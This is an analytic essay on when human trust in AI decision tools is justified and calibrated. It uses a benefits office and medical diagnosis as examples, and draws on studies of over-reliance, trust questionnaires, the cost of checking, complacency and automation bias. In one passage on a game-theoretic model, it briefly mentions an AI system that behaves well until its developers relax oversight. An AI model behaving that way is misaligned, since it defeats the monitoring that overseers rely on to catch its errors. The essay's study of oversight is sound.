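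The theory counts a system as reliable if it is right more often than not, which is a low standard for a cancer test. Durán and Pozzi raise the case of a generally accurate system that tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The system still counts as reliable, and they leave open whether doctors may keep relying on it after such a failure. They also worry that researchers usually have only some of the relevant signs of reliability and may give those too much weight.

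Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify treatment, and they expect doctors to deliberate about what to do with a result. Véliz and colleagues reply that the result can be hard to separate from that decision. An algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the doctor and patient cannot examine the basis of the recommendation, they cannot tell whether the patient would share that judgement.

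A tool can also stop being reliable without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that learns to diagnose serious cancer in doubtful cases when the patient comes from a district with a toxic factory. These diagnoses are right until the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears. After that, the algorithm may send people from the district for unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to see because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks much like one whom surgery has saved. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. They accept that doctors used aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked, but aspirin keeps working the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

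Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, answer that their list of signs was never meant to be complete and that researchers can add others, such as a measure of how uncertain the system is about each result. This deals with the factory example fairly well, because repeated trials could be added to the list. Durán and Jongsma also say that doctors shouldn't be expected to be programmers, but should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the data behind it are good.

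The hidden value judgement is a harder problem. A doctor may see that a recommendation is medically reasonable and still not know how much weight it gives to an extra month of life. But solving this problem doesn't require anyone to understand the tool's inner workings. The tool could predict survival and side effects for each treatment and leave the choice to the patient. She would then need to know that the predictions were reliable, but she could weigh the outcomes herself.

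Buijsman challenges the reliability view's reason for valuing accuracy, which is that it leads to better outcomes. A person usually decides what to do with the system's output, so an accurate system may not improve the outcome. In one experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews without help were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those advised by a system that was 86 per cent accurate were right 53.9 per cent of the time, mostly because they kept their own answers when the system disagreed.

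This shows that a hospital cannot infer the quality of its diagnoses from the accuracy of its tool. But it supports a demand for explanations only if explanations help, and Buijsman admits that most studies of current methods have found little or no improvement. Buijsman replies that these methods do not really make the systems understandable. That may be true, but then hardly any such study could count against the demand. The better evidence comes from a few experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when given explanations designed to make the output easier to check. Buijsman grants that if an opaque system leads to better decisions than an explainable process, outcomes give no reason to reject the opaque system.

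Some uses of an AI system would be wrong even if it were very accurate. Durán and Pozzi discuss a program that classifies people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. They are willing to call it reliable, but say that a judge who sent people to prison because of the shape of their noses would violate their rights. Buijsman thinks computational reliabilism would already reject the program, since experts do not regard facial structure as a sign of criminality. The moral objection holds whichever view is right, because a court should punish people for what they have done, and a face is no evidence of that, however accurately it predicts criminality.

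### A route, a diagnosis and a refusal

A traveller asks a chatbot for the way to her hotel. If the answer is wrong, she might lose half an hour, though street signs will probably alert her sooner. She takes the risk herself and gets the benefit, so she needs no appeal procedure, and whether she should trust the chatbot is almost entirely a question of evidence and prudence. Trusting it too readily would be foolish but would not wrong anyone. This changes if she is driving a coach, because her passengers will share the delay and any danger.

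A doctor uses an opaque tool that classifies a patient's mole as harmless. The patient bears the risk, but he and the doctor want the same thing, and she can ask for his agreement. For that agreement to mean much, she must tell him that she is relying on a program and how often it misses a cancer. He can then request a biopsy or a second opinion. She also needs evidence that the tool works on skin like his, and she has to answer for the diagnosis. If these conditions hold, she does not seem to wrong him by relying on a tool that neither of them understands.

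The benefits official's trust in the software is the hardest to justify. The office and the claimant may want different things, and a refusal takes effect whether or not the claimant agrees. He needs reasons to contest it, and the official has none of her own to give unless she has read his file. A letter that mentions only the software's recommendation gives him nothing to dispute. However accurate the software is, she should not sign a refusal without reading the file unless the software supplies the actual grounds for the refusal and someone at the office can defend them.

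Signing a grant unread is easier to justify, since a mistake mostly costs the public. The office should still either warn the claimant that it may demand the money back or limit how much it can reclaim. Reading every file also has a moral drawback, because people with sound claims wait longer. To save time, the office could let the official trust recommendations to grant and have her read the refusals, though it would have to monitor how much it paid out by mistake.

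### If trust needs checking, what does it save?

One objection to all these conditions is that they defeat part of the purpose of trust, which is to spare people the work of checking. If the official may trust the software only after someone has scrutinised it, she seems to have saved no work. Manzini and colleagues accept that the more evidence a person has, the less she needs to trust, so meeting the conditions for justified trust might leave her with very little need for it.

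The objection leaves out the difference between checking a system and checking each of its outputs. Suppose reviewers reopen 300 refusals, picked at random from 10,000, and find no mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one refusal in a hundred is wrong, after reading only 3 per cent of the files. This can support the office's confidence in the software, but nearly 100 refusals could still be wrong, and each of those claimants would need an appeal.

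The official does not have to check the software herself. One audit can serve every official who uses it, and a regulator can hire specialists whom no claimant could afford. Manzini and colleagues mention that some philosophers call the resulting attitude confidence, or assured reliance, because it rests on outside rules and controls rather than on anyone's motives. A patient who knows nothing about her surgeon can have this kind of confidence in the hospital.

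This moves the trust to the auditor, which raises the question of who checks the auditor. A similar question arises about programs that explain other programs, but it has a better answer here because people can judge an auditor without repeating the audit. They can find out who pays the auditor, whether it has ever published unfavorable findings about a client, and whether anything changed as a result. A tribunal outside the auditor's chain of command also provides evidence about the audit that passed the software if it overturns many refusals.

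Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should trust the trustworthy and not the rest, rather than simply trust more. To do this, they need evidence they can judge. A long technical report rarely helps a claimant. A single published figure, such as the share of refusals that a tribunal overturned last year, could be more useful, although it leaves out everyone who did not appeal.

Leaving the scrutiny to others fails if they check the wrong thing. An audit of the software's average accuracy, for example, may miss its errors on handwritten letters. It also fails if the auditor depends on the supplier for income or for access to the system, if the supplier has changed the software since the audit, or if nobody has the power to act on what the auditor finds.

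Claimants may also have reasons to withhold trust. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) draw on African communitarian philosophy to argue that standards and audits alone cannot establish trust. They treat distrust as a legitimate response from people who have experienced discrimination or surveillance, even when a system complies with every formal principle, and they want developers to work with affected communities over the long term. A claimant who has had a bad experience with an office has reason to doubt an audit that the office commissioned, particularly if an earlier audit approved the system that wronged him. His experience does not show that the office's new software is inaccurate, but if the official knows about that history, she can no longer treat the audit as sufficient reason to sign his refusal unread.

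## How to tell whether trust is calibrated

Even if an audit shows that software is right nine times out of ten, an official may still trust it too much or too little. The standard account of calibrated trust is Lee and See's 2004 review, which took the idea from Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). They plotted a person's trust against the system's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match, and is too high above that line and too low below it.

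Lee and See also described finer mismatches between trust and capability. Trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when capability changes a lot, as when an official trusts software that is right 70 per cent of the time about as much as software that is right 95 per cent of the time. It has low functional specificity if she trusts the system as a whole rather than each function separately, and low temporal specificity if her trust stays the same after an update makes the software worse.

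Functional specificity matters to claimants because software that is accurate on average can still perform poorly on one group of claims. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 800 on claims with typed letters and 200 on claims with handwritten ones. It gets 760 of the typed claims right, or 95 per cent, but only 140 of the handwritten ones, or 70 per cent. Overall, 900 recommendations are right, so an official who expects nine in ten to be right is perfectly calibrated on average. But she expects slightly too little of the software on typed letters and far too much on handwritten ones.

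*CRiDiT* (2026), which presents a testbed for calibrating trust while people use a system, calculates the mismatch as Δ = *H* − *M*, where *H* is an estimate of the person's trust and *M* an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. The person overtrusts the system if Δ is above a chosen threshold, which designers can set lower where the risk is higher. The official's Δ is zero overall, −0.05 on typed letters and 0.2 on handwritten letters. With a threshold of 0.1, she counts as well calibrated overall and on typed letters, but she overtrusts the system on handwritten ones.

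Subtracting a system's accuracy from a user's trust rating only makes sense if both are on the same scale. An official who rates her trust at nine out of ten may just like the software, rather than expect nine in ten of its recommendations to be right. Asking how many of the next hundred recommendations she expects to be right would give a comparable number, but it would measure her belief about the software, not the trust she bases on that belief.

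### Questionnaires and records of decisions

Researchers usually measure the attitude of trust with a questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, reports that McGrath and colleagues tested a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale on current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on it. The scales therefore measure something real, but the review warns that a high or low score does not by itself show good judgement. A very high score may be appropriate for excellent software.

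People who are inclined to trust automation do not always check it poorly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which used a questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those with low scores. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this needs more research.

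To measure behaviour, researchers record people's decisions and calculate some of these rates:

- The agreement rate is the share of all recommendations that the person accepts.
- The switch rate covers cases where the person first decided differently from the system. It is the share of those cases in which she changed her decision to match.
- The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts.
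- The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that she rejects.

The agreement and switch rates include both correct and incorrect recommendations without distinguishing between them. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of the 22 experiments they reviewed reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Over-reliance is hard to interpret alone because an official who rejected every recommendation would get the best possible score, zero.

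Neither rate distinguishes relying on the system from agreeing with it when the person would have reached the same answer alone, so Schemmer and colleagues proposed two narrower measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches her answer when the system is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps her answer when the system is wrong. Both measures require her to decide before she sees the recommendation, which is one reason 20 of the 22 experiments used a workflow with two or more steps.

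Researchers also use the same name for different calculations. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) calculates over-reliance only from cases where the person first disagreed with the system. This leaves out anyone who made the same mistake independently, so its figures can't be compared directly with rates based on all wrong recommendations.

### Three officials and a thousand claims

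Suppose three officials each review the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Assume that rejecting a wrong recommendation corrects it and rejecting a right one creates an error.

| | Official A | Official B | Official C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 880 | 900 | 800 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 70 | 95 | 40 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 | 0 | 100 |
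| Agreement rate | 95% | 99.5% | 84% |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 2.2% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Final errors | 90 | 95 | 140 |

C catches 60 of the software's 100 errors, while A catches 30 and B only five. But C also overturns 100 right recommendations and ends up with 140 errors, the most of the three and 40 more than if nobody had reviewed the claims. A manager who looked only at over-reliance would think C was the best reviewer. One who looked only at final errors would see little difference between A and B, although B accepted almost everything the software recommended.

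Signal detection theory helps explain these results. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and their tendency to reject an output when in doubt. A common measure of this ability is *d′* = *z*(share of wrong outputs rejected) − *z*(share of right outputs rejected), where *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

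For A, this is −0.52 − (−2.01), or 1.49. For C, it is 0.25 − (−1.22), or 1.47. They are almost equally good at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but C is more suspicious. Making A less trusting would bring her results closer to C's but wouldn't make her better at reading a doctor's letter. To catch more errors without also overturning more correct recommendations, she would need more skill or better evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) mentions badly designed interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the things that can stop overseers from noticing signs of a problem.

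C's suspicion reduces errors only where more than about 16 per cent of the software's recommendations are wrong, because she corrects 60 per cent of wrong recommendations but also overturns 11.1 per cent of right ones. The software's error rate is 10 per cent overall but 30 per cent on handwritten letters. If C reviewed only the handwritten letters and accepted the rest unread, and her rates stayed the same, about 80 errors would remain, fewer than any of the three officials produced by reviewing everything. Her rates might be worse on those letters, because people also find handwriting hard to read.

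More scrutiny is therefore not always better when the person doing it also makes mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that organisations often adopt AI to improve on human decisions and then have the same humans oversee it. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. If outcomes are measured by the number of errors, C's review fails that test despite the mistakes she finds.

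C's work could still be valuable if her rejections did not take effect immediately. Suppose a colleague reviewed the 160 files she rejected and decided every one correctly. Only the 40 errors C had missed would remain. The office would have to pay for the second review, but it would benefit from C's suspicion without deciding claims based on her doubts.

### Wrong refusals and wrong grants

Counting final errors treats all mistakes as equal, although a wrong refusal mostly harms the claimant and a wrong grant mostly costs the public money. Suppose a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong grant, and all 1,000 recommendations are refusals. Accepting a wrong recommendation then produces a wrong refusal, and rejecting a right one produces a wrong grant. The total harm, measured in wrong grants, is 230 for A (70 × 3 + 20), 285 for B and 220 for C, so C does the least harm even though she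 makes the most errors.

If all the recommendations are to grant, the harm is 130 for A, 95 for B and 340 for C. B, who hardly ever objects, now does best, and C does worst because each sound grant that C overturns deprives a claimant of his income. In the first case, C does better than A as long as a wrong refusal is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong grant. The office has to make a moral judgement about that ratio, because no experiment can determine it. An office that never writes down a number still makes this judgement, because treating all errors as equal sets the ratio at one.

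This supports reading refusals more closely than grants, but not rejecting refusals at random. C does well only because she can partly tell which refusals are wrong. An official whose trust is perfectly calibrated can still give the claimant's loss too little weight.

### Reported trust and actual reliance

If questionnaire scores closely tracked what people did, researchers could use either measure. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by measuring both in the same people. In an online experiment, participants decided how to assign support resources to university students, with advice from a simulated AI. Of the 298 people in the analysis, 152 saw the AI's suggestion straight away. The other 146 had to decide before seeing it and could then change their decision. About half of each group also saw explanations for the suggestions.

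The researchers set the AI's answers in advance so that its accuracy would match people's. People in the two-step group were right 67 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's advice. Final accuracy across the experiment was 73 per cent, the same as the AI's, so on average people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. Participants accepted about 73 per cent of the AI's suggestions. When the AI disagreed with their first decision, they switched about 35 per cent of the time.

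Average trust on the questionnaire was 3.22 out of 5, slightly above neutral. Reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it statistically accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in each. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure them separately.

Their other main result is that over-reliance was significantly higher in the two-step group, where the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step group. Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong suggestion in the one-step workflow would have about a 61 per cent chance in the two-step workflow. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had suggested in 2021 that making people decide first would reduce over-reliance, and in their abstract Spillner and colleagues report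 only that they found no evidence that it did. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a decision were more open to the AI's advice.

The two-step workflow had no general effect on reported trust. Among people who saw explanations, average trust was higher in the two-step group (3.34 compared with 3.09), while among those who saw none, it was slightly lower (3.20 compared with 3.25). Over-reliance rose in both cases, so a study using only the questionnaire would have missed the rise among people without explanations, whose reported trust hardly changed. Similarly, people who said they knew more about the task reported more trust, but did not rely on the AI significantly more.

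Spillner and colleagues acknowledge limits to the experiment. The scenario was hypothetical and nobody suffered from a wrong answer, so participants may have cared less than an official would. The explanations came from fixed rules and could not reveal a real system's weaknesses. The weak correlation may also be partly due to noise, since an agreement rate includes cases where the person would have reached the same answer alone. The figure of 0.25 should therefore not be assumed to hold in other settings, but these limits do not make the questionnaire a substitute for observing what people do.

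Srinivasan and Thomason found what looks like a much closer relationship. Their participants solved 30 problems with a simulated AI, learning the correct answer after each one and then rating their trust from 0 to 10. The researchers pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by the last trust rating and calculated each group's switch rate. Trust and switching correlated at about 0.80 to 0.95 across three settings. In one setting, medical doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

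These correlations are not comparable with 0.25, because grouping decisions averages out most of the differences between people. The average weights of people at each height would form a fairly neat rising line, but height alone is a poor guide to one person's weight. Similarly, trust may influence reliance across many decisions even if an official's questionnaire reveals little about what she will do with the next file. Srinivasan and Thomason's figures also don't establish the cause, because a doctor who is unsure of her own diagnoses might both trust the AI more and switch more often.

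*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, found that trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance, and the evidence for that effect was fairly weak. A questionnaire that combines competence with warmth or good intentions might therefore show rising trust without any change in reliance.

This limits what studies can show if they measure only trust or only acceptance. If officials report more trust in a survey, it doesn't follow that they accept more wrong recommendations. Rising acceptance may have causes other than trust, such as better software or a longer queue. If Spillner and colleagues are right, the two-step workflow that lets researchers measure switching may also change how much people rely on the AI. Results from two-step experiments may therefore not apply to the official in the benefits office, who sees the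 recommendation first.

### Knowing which recommendations were wrong

Unlike a researcher running an experiment, a benefits office doesn't already know the right answers and has to find them by reworking a sample of cases. The sample needs to include accepted recommendations, since appeals mostly reveal wrong refusals. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of over-reliance. If the office reworks 100 of A's cases and finds ten wrong recommendations, seven of which she accepted, her over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The office would need an even larger sample to produce separate figures for handwritten letters.

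Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that people can calibrate their reliance on a tool only if they know how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. He finds that no such evidence exists for legal AI, although New York's court rules and professional guidance expect lawyers to understand the limits of their tools. He also distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented court case, from errors of omission, such as a relevant case the tool missed. A lawyer can look up a case the tool cites, but she has to redo the research to find one it left out. Similarly, the benefits official can check a figure against a payslip, but her screen won't show that the software overlooked a second doctor's letter.

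Some claims may have no undisputed right answer. Two careful tribunals could disagree about whether someone is too ill to work, and the software's measured accuracy would then depend on which tribunal marked its answers. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the tendency to treat AI-assisted decisions mainly as a problem of calibrating trust, and proposes that people and tools should openly raise and contest such uncertainties. There is also a risk in marking the software against the office's own past decisions, because software that repeats an old injustice will score well and an official who trusts it will look well calibrated.

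Even accurate over-reliance and under-reliance rates do not show how much an official checked. She may read a file carefully and still miss the error, or sign it unread and happen to be right. Similarly, Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that people who supervise AI agents can meet a rule that requires only their approval by rubber-stamping outputs. He proposes that each important decision come with a statement of what would have changed it, so that somebody else can test the reasoning. An official who refuses a claim might write that she would have granted it with a doctor's letter covering March.

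Lumbroso also discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' use of discretion differed by race even when risk scores were identical. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern became visible only when researchers later analysed many cases together. The benefits office would also need to compare officials' rejections of recommendations across groups of claimants, because C may overturn correct recommendations more often for some groups than for others.

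To measure checking itself, the office could record which pages of a file, if any, an official opened, though she might open a page without reading it. It could also add a few invented claims with known mistakes to her queue. If she signed a recommendation that contradicted the only payslip in the file, that would be fairly good evidence that she had not compared the two, and no real claimant would have lost money.

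## Why trust leads people to check less

An official who comes to trust benefits software will probably open fewer case files to check its decisions. Some theories of trust make this true by definition. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought trust spares people from working out every way an interaction could turn out. It also cites Castelfranchi and Falcone, whose strict form of trust conflicts with monitoring, meaning any act aimed at finding out whether another act succeeded.

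In *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, the philosopher Taddeo turns the idea into a formula for trust between programs, such as a buyer and a seller in an automated market. The buyer divides the seller's successful actions by all its actions of that kind and trusts the seller if the result is above a threshold. It then hands over the task without supervising it. If *x* is the share of its resources that the buyer still uses, its level of trust is (1 − 2*x*)³, which is 1 when it uses none, 0 when it uses half and −1 when it uses all of them.

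By this formula, an official who puts a quarter of the possible effort into checking has a trust level of 0.125, whatever she thinks of the software. The formula therefore cannot show whether confidence in the software leads her to check less.

These theories do explain why people would want to check less. Much of the benefit of trusting is the time it saves, so checking less is not a failure in itself. The open question is whether people end up checking too little. Taddeo describes two people who let a bank pay their bills without supervision. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen the bank pay every bill so far. The other picked a bank at random because he did not want to think about bills. They check equally little from day to day, but only the first has good reason to check so little.

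### Trust as occasional checking

Perret and colleagues built a mathematical model in which trusting a partner means checking on them less often. In each of many rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, which means taking advantage of the other. Most such models let players see freely what their partner has done. In this model, checking lowers a player's payoff, much as a buyer has to spend time finding out whether the goods she received are genuine.

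A trusting player in the model starts by checking her partner's move every round. Once she has seen enough cooperation to reach a threshold, she cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks only with probability *p*. If she finds that he has defected, she goes back to checking every round and copies his move from the previous round.

Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, the threshold is five and *p* is 0.1. A round of mutual cooperation is worth 1, and each check reduces the checking player's payoff by 0.1. With a partner who always cooperates, the trusting player loses 0.5 to checking in the first five rounds and an expected 0.45 in the remaining 45, for an expected total of 0.95. A player who checks every round loses 5.

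Checking less often exposes her to a partner who cooperates for five rounds and then starts defecting. Someone who checks every round notices at once. The trusting player takes about ten rounds on average, and in roughly one game in eight she still has not noticed after 20. If she loses 1 in each round he exploits her and gets nothing when both defect, she ends up about 8 worse off than the constant checker. With a steady partner she ends up about 4 better off. In this example, she therefore does better on average by trusting as long as steady partners outnumber treacherous ones by more than about two to one.

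Perret and colleagues tested whether such a strategy could spread by simulating a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was earning more. The trusting strategy competed with four others, including one designed to win trust and then exploit it, and was common in every type of game they studied. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, it was the most successful when checks were moderately expensive.

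Checking could still fall too far. When the researchers cut the probability of a check from 25 to 4 per cent, cooperation rose in the milder games but fell in the prisoner's dilemma. A supplier that can save money by testing its software less is in a similar position once its customers stop checking. Perret and colleagues make a similar comparison to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

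The model shows that checking somewhat less can be beneficial, but it cannot show that people reduce their checking by the right amount, because the researchers chose the threshold and the probability themselves. They mention one experiment that suggests real people behave somewhat like the trusting player. In a repeated investment game, one person sends money to another, who decides how much to return. When investors had to pay to learn what their partner had done, they checked less often, and less in later rounds than in earlier ones.

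The model makes occasional checking look safer than it would be in the benefits office. In the model, a partner who turns bad defects every time, so the next check exposes him, but faulty software still gets most claims right. Suppose an update makes one recommendation in ten wrong, and the official opens one file in ten and catches half the errors in the files she opens. Her chance of finding an error in any given claim is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 200. On average, she would find her first error after 200 claims, about 20 of them with wrong recommendations. But she could not conclude from a single error that the software had changed, because it also made mistakes before the update.

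Overlooking mistakes also helps players keep cooperating in the model, but it has no similar advantage in the office. A player who checks every round and copies her partner's last move will punish an accidental defection. He may then punish her in turn, and cooperation breaks down. The trusting player often misses the accident, so cooperation continues, which is partly why the strategy does well when players make mistakes. The benefits software does not retaliate, so the official protects no relationship by missing its mistake, and a claimant may lose his income.

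### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if it saves more on average than it costs. The average saving is the probability of an error, multiplied by the chance that an official catches it and by the loss it would cause. Suppose 2 per cent of recommended refusals are wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and a wrong refusal costs the claimant £2,000. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × £2,000, or £20, so it is worth making if it takes £15 of staff time.

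Trust affects this calculation by changing the error rate the official expects. At these costs, checking is worthwhile only if more than 1.5 per cent of refusals are wrong. If she comes to believe that the rate is 1 per cent, she will value a check at £10, which is less than it costs, and stop checking. By this rule, she is right to stop if the software has improved. If the rate is still 2 per cent, her misplaced trust has led her to give up checks that were worth making.

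An office that knew the exact error rate might also stop checking. Suppose it bears only a tenth of the loss from a wrong refusal, perhaps in staff time for appeals, and the claimant bears the rest. Each check is now worth £2 to the office and still costs £15. The office would have no financial reason to start checking again until 15 per cent of refusals were wrong. Better calibrated trust would not change this, because the office already knows how often the software fails. Whether it may impose that risk on claimants is a moral question, but at the current error rate, checking would save the office money only if it bore more than £1,500 of each £2,000 loss.

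Compensation could provide that incentive, but only if the errors are discovered. If one in four wrongly refused claimants appeals, and the office repays only those who appeal, it pays an average of £500 per wrong refusal, and checking still costs more than it saves. Auditing closed cases would reveal more claimants whom the office would have to repay, so a purely self-interested manager might prefer not to do it.

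An office applying the same rule can increase its net benefit by checking only the claims with handwritten letters. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims have typed letters and an error rate of 0.5 per cent, while the other 200 have handwritten letters and an error rate of 8 per cent. The overall rate is still 2 per cent. Checking all 1,000 files saves £20,000 at a cost of £15,000. Checking only the handwritten claims saves £16,000 at a cost of £3,000, so the net benefit rises from £5,000 to £13,000. An official who trusted the software on typed letters and stopped opening those files would be using her time well, even though she would do four-fifths fewer checks.

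This leaves four wrong refusals among the unchecked typed claims. The office also would not notice if the software became worse at reading typed letters. The rule takes into account only the error a check may catch in that file, and leaves out what the check reveals about later files.

### How unchecked errors hide themselves

Suppose that in one year the software makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. Officials check half of the files, so they see about ten of the wrong decisions, and they catch half of those. The next year, the software's error rate doubles, but officials trust it more and check only a tenth of the files.

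| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 40 |
| Files checked | 500 | 100 |
| Errors found | 5 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 38 |
| Errors found per 100 checks | 1 | 2 |

More than twice as many errors have got through, but a manager who counts the errors found will see a fall from five to two and may conclude that the software has improved. At the new rate of checking, officials would not find five errors again until the error rate reached 10 per cent. If they stopped checking altogether, they would find no errors, and the software would appear to make none.

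The same thing can happen to a rule like Taddeo's, which bases trust on the share of past actions that succeeded. If the office counts every decision as a success unless someone has found a mistake in it, the software's apparent success rate rises from 99.5 to 99.8 per cent even though its true accuracy has fallen from 98 to 96 per cent. The higher apparent rate gives officials a reason to check even less the following year, which will push it up again. This could happen even if each official responds sensibly to the figures she sees, because the figures leave out most of the errors.

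The manager could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors found by the number of checks, which shows that the rate rose from one per 100 checks to two. But these numbers would not be enough to show that the software had become worse. If the true rate of finding errors had stayed at one per 100, there would still be about a one in four chance of finding two or more in 100 checks. Cutting back on checks therefore makes a decline harder to detect, even for someone who calculates the rate correctly.

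The division also works only if officials choose files the same way each year, preferably at random. If they drop the easy files and keep the suspicious ones, they will find more errors per check even if the software has not changed. If they check more hurriedly, they will find fewer, and the software may seem to have improved.

Errors can also go unnoticed because people or machines correct their effects. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described automatic controls in industrial plants that compensated for a developing fault, so operators did not see the trend until the process was beyond control. In the benefits office, telephone staff might reverse wrong refusals for claimants who call, without recording that the software caused them. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. For example, benefits software that cannot read a letter could stop and alert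 the official instead of guessing.

### Complacency and automation bias

The inspection rule describes someone who weighs whether checking is worthwhile, but people often stop checking without deciding to. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on two ways this happens. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its risk of error warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed explaining both in terms of attention.

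An official who signs a refusal without reading it because her phone is ringing may be complacent. One who opens the file, sees that a payslip contradicts the recommendation and assumes the software must have used information she doesn't have is showing automation bias. She has checked the file, and a record of opened pages would show it. Trust can therefore make checks less likely to catch errors, as well as less frequent. If the chance of catching an error falls from 50 to 30 per cent in the earlier example, the value of a check falls from £20 to £12, which is less than it costs. Her manager might then reasonably tell her to stop checking, although it would be better to teach her to take evidence like the payslip seriously.

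According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This suggests that when an official has more work than she can do, trust influences which part she neglects, rather than simply stopping her from checking. She is more likely to neglect a file the software has already processed than a claimant at the counter. Giving her fewer other tasks might therefore lead her to check more, even if her opinion of the software stays the same.

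A missed error does not by itself show that an official was complacent. Even if she checks exactly as many files as the risk warrants, she will miss errors in the files she leaves unchecked. To establish complacency, someone has to work out how much checking was warranted by what was known before the error came to light, and compare that with how much she did.

People also miss errors when they have too little to do. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 onwards to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The experiments concerned continuous visual attention, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly to someone who reviews one file after another, but errors can be just as rare in that work. If 2 per cent of the software's recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches half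 of the errors, she finds one in every 100 files, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes a file. If the software improves until only 0.2 per cent are wrong and she still catches half, finding one takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

A fall in checking after an office introduces software may be partly due to boredom rather than trust. Even someone who deeply distrusted the software would get tired of reading file after file without finding a mistake. An experiment meant to test the effect of trust therefore has to separate it from the effect of boredom. It could give two groups of officials software with the same error rate but tell only one group that the software had an excellent record. Any difference in checking would then be hard to attribute to how often errors appeared.

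### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The article's central irony is that a more advanced control system may make the human operator's contribution more crucial. Designers regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks that could not be automated. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, published the same year (1983), described the resulting jobs as having very high responsibility but very little to do.

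Monitoring is one of the tasks that automation leaves to the operator, and Bainbridge thought it could be impossible. Engineers install a computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the computer takes more factors into account and works faster than she does, she cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor for the task in the first place, it is unclear why her judgement should determine which decisions to accept.

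This objection is weaker for the benefits office than for a chemical plant. The official can pause a claim for as long as she needs. She may be worse than the software at judging claims overall, but she can still compare a payslip with the figure on the screen and see that the software has read a 7 as a 1. The objection is stronger when the recommendation depends on a pattern across thousands of past cases, because nothing in the file would let her confirm or refute it.

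Automation also weakens the skills that checking requires. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. People who had once run plants by hand could monitor automated ones reasonably well, but the next generation would never have learned how. An official who spent ten years deciding claims herself can recognize a suspicious doctor's letter. A new colleague who has only seen the system's recommendations may open just as many files but notice less. More errors would then get through, even though the office's records would show no fall in checking.

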